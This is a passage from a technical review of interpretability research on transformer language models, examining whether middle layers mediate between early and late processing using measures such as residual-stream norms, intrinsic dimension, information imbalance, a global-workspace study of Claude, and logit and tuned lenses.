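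A high correlation across layers is almost guaranteed, because an autoencoder has to reproduce the state it receives, and a longer state generally requires larger feature values. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. If the dictionary's directions are close to perpendicular and the reconstruction is good, the squared norm roughly equals the sum of the squared feature values. The norm and the feature values will therefore rise together whether or not the late layers do more reasoning.

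Comparisons at a fixed layer avoid this problem and favour the hypothesis. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm is consistently higher when the model reasons step by step than when it answers directly. The paper's theorem explains the difference by assuming that reasoning adds a component roughly perpendicular to the rest of the state, which increases the norm. If reasoning instead replaced part of the state, it could leave the norm unchanged.

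They also multiplied unusually long states in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1 and compared the damage with that from shrinking the same share of states at random. In Qwen3-14B, shrinking even a few of the long states severely reduced performance, while random shrinking did much less harm.

Scaling a state by 0.1 leaves the next part's input the same, because normalisation removes the factor, but it reduces the weight of the existing content relative to later updates. In the earlier example, shrinking a state of norm 100 to 10 cuts its share of the final squared norm from 64 per cent to under 2. A state of norm 200 would keep nearly 7 per cent, so if the two tokens mattered equally, shrinking the longer state should do less damage. It did more, which suggests that the answer depends on the tokens with long states.

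This evidence is about tokens within a layer, but the balancing claim is about differences between layers. A token can stand out at layer 34 because it carries an important step of the argument, but that doesn't show that layer 34 does more than layer 17. The norms in these models also rise towards the end of the network rather than peaking in the middle, which doesn't fit the claim.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that important tokens need states with larger norms because the model has to separate the scores of competing next words more sharply. In models with a final normalisation step, which include Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, a larger norm alone can't do this, because doubling the final state leaves every score unchanged. A large norm might still help by protecting the state's content from later updates, which would fit the result of the intervention. They also find higher total norms on harder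 benchmarks, but if they sum norms over a whole response, as they do when they use the norm to choose among candidate answers, longer responses automatically get higher totals. They describe the norm as an incomplete measure of reasoning that probably mixes several factors.

*Capacity without Access*, a paper from ICML 2026, raises a different objection to judging layers by how much they alter the stream. Instead of norms, it uses the covariance of each layer's states, which describes how many directions the states vary in and how strongly. It then measures how much of that variation lies in directions that affect the output. The middle layers retain a rich variety of features but project only weakly onto those directions. When the researchers added a small path from intermediate layers straight to the output step, the model's behaviour changed in ways that suggested the features were present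 but hard for the output to use.

Layers where the norm stays level and the state changes direction only slightly may therefore still hold much of what the model has computed. This both supports and weakens the balancing claim. The middle layers hold more information than their small updates imply, but their states are poorly matched to the output, whereas layers that mediate between early and late processing would need to make early results usable.

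## Where a layer's state relates to both input and output

The third premise of the balancing claim is that early and late processing meet in the middle. Testing it requires measures that compare a middle layer's state with both the input text and the output prediction. The state's norm does not measure how much it has in common with either.

### A measure that could give "balance" a meaning

Information imbalance compares two layers through their neighbours. Suppose we run 10,000 texts through a model and record each text's state at layer A and at layer B. For every text, we find its nearest neighbour at layer A, then look up how that neighbour ranks at layer B, from 1 for the closest to 9,999 for the most distant. With N texts, the imbalance is

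Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × average rank at B

If the nearest neighbour at A is always the nearest at B too, the average rank is 1 and Δ is 0.0002. If closeness at A is unrelated to closeness at B, the average rank is about 5,000 and Δ is about 1. A low imbalance means A predicts B well.

Closeness at A can predict closeness at B better than the reverse. For example, if A records both the topic and the language of a text but B records only the language, texts that are close at A will also be close at B, but many texts that are close at B will be far apart at A.

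A balanced layer can be defined as one whose imbalance with the first layer equals its imbalance with the last. Every network has such a point, because the imbalance with the first layer starts near zero and ends high, while the imbalance with the last layer starts high and ends near zero. The value at which the two curves cross shows how well the layer's state predicts both ends. If they cross at 0.1, the state predicts both fairly well, but if they cross at 0.7, it predicts neither and is balanced only in being equally far from both.

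### The high-dimensional phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing balance directly in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, where they measured the imbalance between each layer and the first and last layers. They studied five pre-norm models with 32 layers each: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. They took 50,000 extracts of about 20 words from each of three text collections and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each extract, the only one that can draw on the whole extract.

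They also measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features needed to describe the states locally. A coiled wire takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire locates any point on it. The estimate is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, a sphere's radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to contain twice as many points. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so measuring it gives d.

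In all five models, the intrinsic dimension is in the tens at most, although the states have 4,096 entries. It rises to a peak across the layers and then falls. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak follows near the output, and it is smaller than the first in every model except OLMo, where the two are equally high.

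Untrained models don't have the peak, and it nearly disappears when the words of the text are shuffled. Models with an earlier peak tend to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. That correlation covers 15 combinations of model and text collection but only five models, so other differences between the models could explain it.

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers to read various properties of a sentence from each layer's state. From around the start of the peak, the classifiers can no longer reliably predict the sentence's length, and they become much worse at identifying its words. Over the same layers, they reach their best or nearly best accuracy at detecting swapped words, reversed clauses and words that make no sense in context. That accuracy then stays roughly constant to the end of the network, while accuracy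 at identifying individual words partly recovers.

### What the imbalance shows

States near the dimension peak predict the input poorly. The imbalance with the first layer has a local peak there in four of the models, and a less clear one in OLMo. The imbalance with the last layer has no clear relation to the dimension peak. Before the peak, the states move rapidly away from the input but only slightly closer to the output.

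This fits a change of processing better than a balance, in which we would expect the middle layers' states to predict both input and output. Cheng and colleagues describe layers that analyze the input, followed by layers that refine the prediction. They also counted how many later layers each layer predicts with an imbalance of at most 0.1. The count dips at the dimension peak, so the states there resemble fewer of the layers after them.

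The case against balance isn't conclusive, because the measure covers only the last token's position. At the first layer, that token's state reflects little besides the token itself, so two extracts are close mainly if they end in similar words. By the middle, the state reflects the whole extract, and it would be strange if it still grouped extracts by their final word. The other tokens keep their own residual streams, which later layers can still read through attention, so the input remains available even if the last token's state no longer resembles it.

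Later layers can also use information from a layer whose state doesn't resemble theirs. The classifiers show that the grammatical and semantic information available at the peak remains available afterwards, as one would expect if later layers use it. But this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers inside and outside the peak to establish a causal connection.

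Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found more evidence of a handover. They used each layer's states to predict the brain activity of three people who had listened to 20 hours of podcasts. The layers that predict it best tend to have the highest intrinsic dimension. In OPT 1.3B, layer 17 of 24 predicts brain activity best, and the error in next-token predictions decoded from the state begins to fall sharply at the same layer. In Pythia 6.9B, dimension and brain prediction both peak at layer 13 of 32, but the shift towards next-token prediction is more gradual.

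The match with brain activity is little evidence of balance by itself, but the fall in prediction error helps locate the change from early to late processing. On this account, early layers build a description of the text and later layers turn it into a prediction, and the boundary between them in OPT 1.3B is 71 per cent of the way through the network.

### Better embeddings in the middle

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "balance", but for something different. The paper tests how well each layer's states work as embeddings, vectors that represent a whole text for purposes such as sorting or grouping. Its 32 tasks cover classification, clustering and reranking (reordering search results by relevance).

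On nearly every task, some intermediate layer performs better than the final one. The average improvement ranges from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer is often near the middle of the network. Picking the best of several dozen layers will produce some improvement by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gains near the top of that range.

Skean and colleagues explain the result as a balance between compression and preservation, in which a good middle layer discards low-level noise but keeps the information needed for tasks. This trade-off occurs within one state and doesn't require the layer to pass anything between early and late layers or to affect the model's predictions. A state halfway through the model could be an excellent summary of a text because it is less tied to individual words and not yet specialized for choosing the next one.

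The pattern also isn't specific to transformers. Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention, also has better embeddings in earlier layers than in its final one. This makes a general explanation more likely, such as Skean and colleagues' suggestion that the final layer is too specialized for the next token.

Their evidence for compression is harder to interpret because they measure compression by entropy, which a single token with a very large norm can lower in the middle layers. The embedding scores don't have this problem because they measure performance directly, but they can't show which kind of compression makes a layer useful.

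### The generalization ridge

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing narrows down another. If eight next tokens are equally likely and a layer's state rules out four of them, the state provides 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the token. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) define predictive information as the mutual information between a layer's state and the correct output. They found that it rises through the network, peaks before the end and then falls. They call the peak a generalization ridge because they think these layers hold the features that transfer best to unfamiliar data.

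Chang and colleagues' most detailed results come from a 12-layer GPT-2 model trained further on arithmetic. Each sequence contains numbers that increase by a fixed step and wrap around at some limit, mixed with random noise, and the model has to predict the last number. The limit is 13 in the familiar sequences and differs in the unfamiliar ones. They also measured the accuracy of answers taken directly from each layer's state.

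| Layer | Estimated predictive information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.128 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.259 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.294 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100% | 41.4% |

Predictive information peaks at layers 10 and 11 of 12, which is barely intermediate because only one layer follows. It also doesn't track accuracy closely. Between layers 10 and 11, accuracy on unfamiliar sequences drops by 14 percentage points while predictive information stays the same. Predictive information then falls by more than half between layers 11 and 12, but accuracy hardly changes. At layer 8, about 41 per cent of unfamiliar sequences are correct but none of the familiar ones are, which is hard to interpret as better generalization.

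The drop at layer 12 cannot mean that the answer is missing, since the model gets every familiar sequence right from that layer's state. It must partly reflect the way Chang and colleagues estimate mutual information. They scale all vectors to length 1 and give each pair a similarity of

exp(−distance²/2)

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0.37 and opposite ones 0.14. The score compares the pattern of similarities among states with the pattern among the embeddings of the correct tokens. A state can therefore contain the answer in a form the model decodes perfectly and still score low, because the states are arranged differently from the embeddings.

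The location of the ridge changes with the task. In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B summarize news articles, and compared the models' states with the whole reference summary instead of one token. Predictive information peaked in the early-to-intermediate layers. A summary as a whole depends on the article's content, which may explain why earlier states match it better.

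The ridge also depends on the network's depth. When Chang and colleagues cut GPT-2 down to eight layers and trained it on puzzles about family relationships, predictive information rose all the way to the output. A nine-layer version had a shallow peak, and the full twelve-layer model had a clear one. If a peak marked a step that every transformer must perform, the eight-layer model should have had one too.

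Some causal evidence about the late layers comes from an experiment in which researchers froze the model's weights and trained only a factor that scales each layer's update. The factors for the last layers were lower after training on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. This fits the researchers' idea that late layers specialize in the training data, and a layer just before that specialization could well have the most transferable features. But the result gives no reason to think that this layer connects early processing with late processing.

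### Why some profiles dip in the middle

If middle layers have more varied states, we might expect every measure of variety to peak there. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found the reverse in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One of their measures is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance of a layer's states:

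(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If ten directions have equal variance, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 99 per cent of the variance, the ratio is about 1.02, however the remaining 1 per cent is divided. The ratio is then divided by the number of directions so that models of different widths can be compared.

In all eight models, this ratio falls to its lower limit in the middle layers and rises again in the final ones. In the early layers, the ratio is high in the Qwen models, which gives an hourglass profile, but near the lower limit in the Llama and Mistral models, where it rises only towards the end. A second measure, effective rank, has the same profiles.

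Massive activations could explain both the dip and the difference between families. Chakraborty and colleagues pool all tokens, so one token with a massive activation can dominate the variance. Massive activations start too early in LLaMA3 8B for a wide phase to come before them, but late enough in Qwen2 7B. This match is suggestive, although the model versions may differ. Chakraborty and colleagues report that giving less weight to extreme coordinates leaves their rankings and conclusions unchanged. But the rankings mainly use states from the last layer, so their stability is weak evidence about what causes the dip.

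The same explanation reconciles the dip with the peak that Cheng and colleagues found, even in models from the same families. They recorded only the last token of each extract, so the first token was excluded, and they estimated dimension from distances between close neighbours rather than from total variance. The middle layers can therefore have one dominant direction across all tokens and an unusually rich local structure among ordinary ones. The choice of measure also makes a large difference in Cheng and Antonello's results. In Pythia 6.9B, how well a layer predicts brain activity has a correlation of 0.90 with its intrinsic dimension, but of −0.05 with its participation ratio.

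### A shared workspace

The best case for a middle stage that serves the rest of the network comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) borrow from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain has many specialized processes that work separately and a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them. They looked for something with this function in Claude, without taking a position on whether the model has experiences.

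They began by finding a direction in each layer's state for every token in the vocabulary. For layer l, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would change the final state at the same position and at later ones:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it captures general effects rather than those of a particular context. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per token. Moving the state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to produce "spider", now or later in the text. In the middle layers, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any position, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

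### Where the workspace begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the active directions are mostly noise. Within the workspace, they correspond to concepts that stay active over several neighbouring tokens, and in later layers they correspond mainly to the next token.

These boundaries come from the directions, so the method might be failing to detect earlier content. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the directions. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changes roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38 per cent of depth, it stays close to one country or the other and switches abruptly between them at some intermediate mixture.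 This is independent evidence that processing changes at the lower boundary.

### Testing the workspace by changing it

Their causal tests replace one concept with another while leaving the rest of the state alone. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally produces 8. Exchanging the "spider" direction for "ant" in the middle layers changes the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, such exchanges produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

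Exchanging the intermediate concept works about 17 per cent earlier than exchanging the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", both exchanges should work at the same depth. The model therefore represents the intermediate result first and uses it to compute the answer. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the direction for 21 becomes the most active at around 71 per cent of depth, the direction for 42 about eight percentage points later, and the direction for 49 only in the final layers.

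A shared workspace should also let different processes use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. This is fair evidence that several later processes can use the same direction, though the many failures show that the directions capture only part of what those processes use.

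These experiments come closer to testing the balancing claim than any measurement of norms, dimension or mutual information. They show that the middle layers hold some results of earlier processing in a form that later processing depends on. However, much of the model's processing bypasses the workspace. Changing "Spanish" to "French" in the workspace while the model reads a Spanish passage changes the model's answer when it is asked to name the language, but the model still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active directions at each position, accuracy on questions with intermediate steps could fall to near zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification hardly changed.

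The workspace therefore carries only certain kinds of information between early and late layers. It covers more than half of the network, and its midpoint is at about 65 per cent of depth.

The evidence comes mainly from one company's study of its own models, though the study received some outside scrutiny before publication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

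### What part the norm plays

These experiments mainly keep the norms of the changes equal. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then tried to change its choice. They split each concept's representation into the part made up of workspace directions and the remainder, and made equal-sized changes to each. Changing the workspace part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while changing the remainder did so in only 5 per cent. Changes of equal size can therefore have very different effects, depending on their direction.

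The norm would also be a poor way to detect the workspace. If the workspace's contents made up 10 per cent of a state's squared length and were perpendicular to the rest, removing them would shorten the state by only about 5 per cent, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95. A model could therefore lose most of its ability to handle intermediate steps with almost no visible change in its norm profile.

### Comparing the depths

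The measures do not agree on a single middle.

| Study | Model | Measure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B | High intrinsic dimension | About 20–60% |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT 6.7B | High intrinsic dimension | About 53–72% |
| Cheng and Antonello | Pythia 6.9B | Peak in dimension and brain prediction | 41% |
| Cheng and Antonello | OPT 1.3B | Peak in brain prediction | 71% |
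| Skean and colleagues | Several architectures | Best embeddings | Often near the middle |
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, arithmetic | Peak in predictive information | 83–92% |
| Chang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, summaries | Peak in predictive information | Early to intermediate layers |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Mistral | Lowest participation ratio | Middle layers |
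| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Workspace | About 38–92% |

Some of the spread reflects differences between models, since the dimension peak comes much later in OPT than in the other four. But predictive information peaks at different depths depending on the task, so input and output do not meet at a fixed layer. The ranges for intrinsic dimension and the workspace overlap from about 40 to 60 per cent of model depth, but they come from different models and could reflect different processes.

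None of these peaks or dips is known to coincide with a norm peak at ordinary tokens. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, much of the high-dimensional phase falls in roughly layers 5 to 15, where Shemiranifar found that the average norm changes least, staying nearly level, in instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In OPT, Peng and colleagues found that the norm grows steadily, so it has no peak to match the later rise in dimension.

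In Llama 3 8B, the first token's norm stays high throughout the high-dimensional phase, but it is also high in most other layers, so a high norm doesn't identify the layers where dimension peaks.

These comparisons combine studies that used different texts, so they could miss a small peak, and they do not cover the L1 norm or LLaMa-3B. It would be worth finding a single model in which one of these measures peaks at the same layer as the norm of ordinary tokens, because a uniform change in scale could not explain the match. Multiplying every state at a layer by the same factor changes neither the ranking of each state's neighbours nor the layer's intrinsic dimension, and Chang and colleagues remove length before estimating predictive information.

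## What the logit lens shows about the middle layers

The logit lens shows which word the model would produce from a given layer's state, whereas intrinsic dimension, information imbalance and mutual information describe how a layer's states are arranged. If early and late processing meet in the middle layers, a prediction should start to form there, and researchers can use the lens to look for it layer by layer.

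### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

The logit lens takes the model's own output step, normalisation followed by multiplication by the unembedding matrix W, and applies it to the state h after an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(h))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues credit the logit lens to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020 (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). They note that the model's real scores are W · Norm(h + all later updates). The lens therefore gives the output the model would produce if every later layer added nothing.

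Suppose a model has a width of 2 and must continue "They sailed across the" with one of three words. Its unembedding matrix has one row for each word: (2, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "sea" and (−1, 1) for "moon". After a middle layer, the residual stream is (7, 1).

1. The root mean square of the entries is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the normalised state is (1.4, 0.2).
2. Multiplying this by each row gives scores of 2.8 for "the", 0.4 for "sea" and −1.2 for "moon".
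3. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent.

At this layer, the logit lens gives "the". If the remaining layers add (−6, 6), the final stream is (1, 7), which normalises to (0.2, 1.4). The probabilities are then 7, 77 and 16 per cent, and the model produces "sea".

### Why the lens cannot see a norm peak

The two states in this example have the same length, about 7.1, so the norm profile is flat even though the prediction changes completely. Tripling the middle state to (21, 3) creates a peak in the norm profile, but normalisation removes the factor of three, so the lens gives the same probabilities as before. The norm profile and the lens reading can therefore change independently, because the first depends on the state's length and the second on its direction.

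This holds only if the researcher normalises the state first. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does so explicitly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the formula as W · h. Without normalisation, the tripled state would produce the same top word but a much more confident prediction, so a norm peak could look like a rise in confidence in the middle layers.

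The lens also misses information that later layers use but that doesn't yet make any particular word more likely. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that the top-ranked word at layer 10 may rank lower in later layers.

### A correction for each layer

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the lens's top word is often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The lens can also favour some words systematically. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differ from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, far more than the 0.0068 bits between the smallest and largest Pythia models the researchers compared.

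Belrose and colleagues therefore train a correction for each layer, which they call the tuned lens:

tuned lens(h) = lens(A·h + b)

The vector b represents what later layers add on average, which the plain lens sets to zero. The matrix A corrects for drift, where the same information can lie along different directions at different depths. Training adjusts A and b to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible, and leaves the model unchanged.

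In the toy model, if later layers add (−6, 6) for every text, the best correction is b = (−6, 6), and the tuned lens gives "sea" at the middle layer instead of "the". This is reasonable because adding a constant involves no further processing of the text. But a trained correction can also approximate changes that later layers do compute from the text, if those changes are predictable enough. The tuned lens may therefore show a prediction before the model has formed it.

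The fixed vector b also makes the tuned lens's output depend slightly on the state's norm, though the output still doesn't measure the norm. For example, doubling the middle state to (14, 2) and adding b gives (8, 8), which makes "the" and "sea" equally likely.

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They erased one direction at a time at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and measured the effect on the lens's output and on the model's. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the directions that matter to the lens generally matter to the model too.

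### Two accounts of how a prediction develops

In gradual refinement, each layer improves the prediction a little, so there is no special layer where early and late processing meet. In staged processing, early layers work on the text without favouring a next word, and the prediction appears only after a transition, usually past the middle of the network.

An average over many words can make these two accounts look alike. Suppose a model has 12 layers and the correct word appears abruptly for a different 100 of 1,200 tokens at each layer. Average accuracy would rise smoothly by 8.3 percentage points per layer, although no single prediction developed gradually. Gradual change can also look abrupt when researchers look only at the top word. If a word gains two percentage points of probability at every layer, it still moves from second place to first at one layer.

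### Evidence for gradual refinement

Belrose and colleagues favour the gradual account. With the tuned lens, predictions converge fairly smoothly on the final output, and perplexity tends to fall from layer to layer.

They also tested whether updates move the stream in a direction that improves the prediction. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that worsens the prediction fastest, so a helpful update should point against it. In Pythia 6.9B, updates did so at least 95 per cent of the time at all 32 layers. The cosines between updates and gradients were small, never above 0.05 in size, but far larger than expected by chance, since only about one in twenty pairs of random vectors of that dimension had a cosine below −0.0006. Updates therefore tend to improve the prediction throughout the network, though different layers may do different kinds of work.

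*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives accuracies for both lenses at every layer of a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens. The table below shows some of these layers, numbered from 0. The last column is the average gain per layer since the row above.

| Layer | Correct top word, logit lens | Correct top word, tuned lens | Gain per layer, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 2.1 points |
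| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 2.4 points |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.3 points |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 2.1 points |

Accuracy rises at every layer, as it should if the network refines its predictions gradually. But 45 per cent of the total improvement occurs in layers 7 to 9, which lie between 58 and 83 per cent of the way through the network. The plain lens makes the change look more abrupt because it underestimates the early layers' accuracy. Some correct predictions are also lost in later layers, since the correct word ranks first at some layer for 47 per cent of tokens but at the final layer for only 39 per cent.

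### From common words to suitable ones

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) combines elements of both accounts in a broader study that applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions are among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third in the last layer. About 80 per cent of those early predictions change before the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

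It is debatable whether the model is really guessing. A correction trained to match the final output will favour common words, the safest forecast, whenever the state contains little information. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues tested for this by training a lens in which the most common token had a thousandth of its usual influence, and that token still dominated the early readings. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but the common words may still appear only because the early states contain little information about the next word.

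The layer at which a word first becomes the logit lens's top prediction varies by word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happens on average at around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia completes a fact with a three-token answer, the first token emerges at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. This spread is hard to reconcile with a single layer where early processing ends and prediction begins.

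Multiple-choice questions show a clearer transition. The valid options, such as A, B, C and D, reach the top ranks within about the first half of the network, and the later layers select one of them. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues checked this without the lens by copying Pythia 6.9B's state at the answer position from a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens had placed the transition.

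After an early swap, the later layers must use attention to get the letter options from other tokens in the question. The transition therefore marks the point by which the answer position holds the context information needed to answer.

### The middle phase in Llama 2

The best-known evidence for stages comes from translation. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, uses English internally when it works in other languages. In one task, the model had to translate a word such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. The researchers chose words whose Chinese and English translations are each a single token, so the lens could show the probability of each.

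They chose the plain logit lens because a tuned lens learns to turn each state into the model's final answer. A tuned lens would have converted any English in the middle layers into Chinese, hiding what they were looking for.

In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they found three phases.

| Layers | Uncertainty of the reading | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
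| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

An uncertainty of 14 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, half of Llama 2's vocabulary, while 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to choosing among two to four. Uncertainty drops from the higher level to the lower around the middle of the network, and the smaller Llama 2 models follow the same sequence.

Wendler and colleagues also measured token energy, which indicates how closely a state points towards the directions that represent words, compared with how closely those directions point towards one another. It stays at around 20 per cent until layer 70, then rises to 30 per cent, so most of the state in the middle phase has little to do with choosing the next word. They suggest that these layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because of the training data, and that the last phase turns the concepts into words of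 the required language. They don't conclude that the model first translates into English.

If this is right, the middle phase holds the meaning of the answer after the model has moved away from the input's wording but before it has settled on the output's. This fits the idea of a middle stage between input and output better than any other lens result. However, the phase lies in the second half of the model, from 51 to 88 per cent of depth, and the evidence comes from simple tasks with one-word answers. The plain lens is also least reliable in early layers, which could partly explain why it shows no prediction in the first half.

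Wendler and colleagues do not use norms in their explanation. They describe the states as points on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the model's width. This is true of the normalised copies that the lens reads, but not of Llama 2's residual stream.

### Newer models and another lens

Later work on other models also puts the main change past the middle. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to two models that respond to speech, and counted how often the model's final choice was among the lens's top three words. In Kimi-Audio, the rate was zero before layer 19, rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rise was less abrupt. The rate reached 40 per cent in the middle layers and climbed steadily from layer 21. If both models have 28 layers, like the 7B version of Qwen2.5, layer 21 is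 three quarters of the way through.

Those transitions may look later than they are. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses only the last ten layers for its lens analysis, partly because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. A newer method, the J-lens, reads more from the middle layers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) writes it as W · Norm(J·h), where J is the average derivative that Gurnee and colleagues used to find a workspace in Claude. With it, they could read concepts from well before the midpoint. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a layer may contribute to the answer even when the logit lens reads nothing from it.

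### Top words settle in order

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) argue for a series of late steps rather than a transition in the middle. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, they studied what happens after the lens's top word stops changing, using about 60,000 tokens of news text and the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The top word tended to settle first, then the second, and so on. They propose that the model works through a sequence of separate tasks, one for each rank, and argue that the sharp transitions between tasks challenge the view that the model refines its predictions gradually.

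A simple classifier identified from a hidden state which of the first five ranks the model was supposedly working on, with 91 per cent accuracy compared with 20 per cent by chance. Another experiment used pairs of tokens with the same final prediction, where one had settled much earlier than the other, for example at layer 25 instead of 40. Copying the settled state into the next layer of the slower token's run often made the prediction settle there at once. States from before the settling point almost never had this effect.

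These results are weaker evidence for separate tasks than they seem, mainly because an untrained GPT-2 XL, which has learned no tasks, also settles its top words in order, at least up to the fourth. The order may come from the scores themselves. When thousands of scores are drawn at random from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and second highest is usually larger than the gap between the second and third. Small later updates are then less likely to change the top word than to reorder the words below it.

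The intervention has a similar problem. It replaces the slower token's whole state with one from a run in which later layers left the top word unchanged. In another run on the same text, we expect later layers to do much the same, whether or not there is a signal that the first task is finished.

Lioubashevski and colleagues study what happens after the leading word has settled, and include only tokens for which it settles within the first 85 per cent of the layers. The settling point varies from token to token, so if it is a transition, it isn't tied to a fixed group of middle layers.

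### Changing the input or changing the prediction

The most direct test of a hand-over changes the states instead of only reading them. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as which month comes four months after March. With 12 starting months and 12 intervals, there are 144 questions. They used two kinds of intervention at each layer:

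- To change the input, they shifted the state at the starting month's token from, say, March towards May. The shift was the difference between the average states for the two months.
- To change the prediction, they shifted the state at the last token from one answer towards another, using averages over questions with the same answer.

Changing the input had more effect than changing the prediction in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the reverse held in the last third. That would put the switch at about layer 21 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and about layer 19 of 28 in Qwen. Changing the interval instead of the month gave the same early effect.

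This is good causal evidence for staged processing, though it comes from one task. Altering the month at its original token stops affecting the prediction because the last token has already received the month through attention. As in the multiple-choice experiment, the hand-over is a transfer of information from earlier tokens to the one where the model makes its prediction.

Haim and McNamee also tested direction and length separately. In the late layers, giving the last token's state the average direction for another answer, while keeping its length, still changed the prediction. Changing only the length, to the average for the other month, failed to change the prediction at every layer and for every kind of intervention. They also compared pairs of different tokens from ordinary text. In the late phase, tokens whose states pointed in similar directions tended to have similar predictions.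 The straight-line distance between states, which also depends on their lengths, had no stable relation to the predictions.

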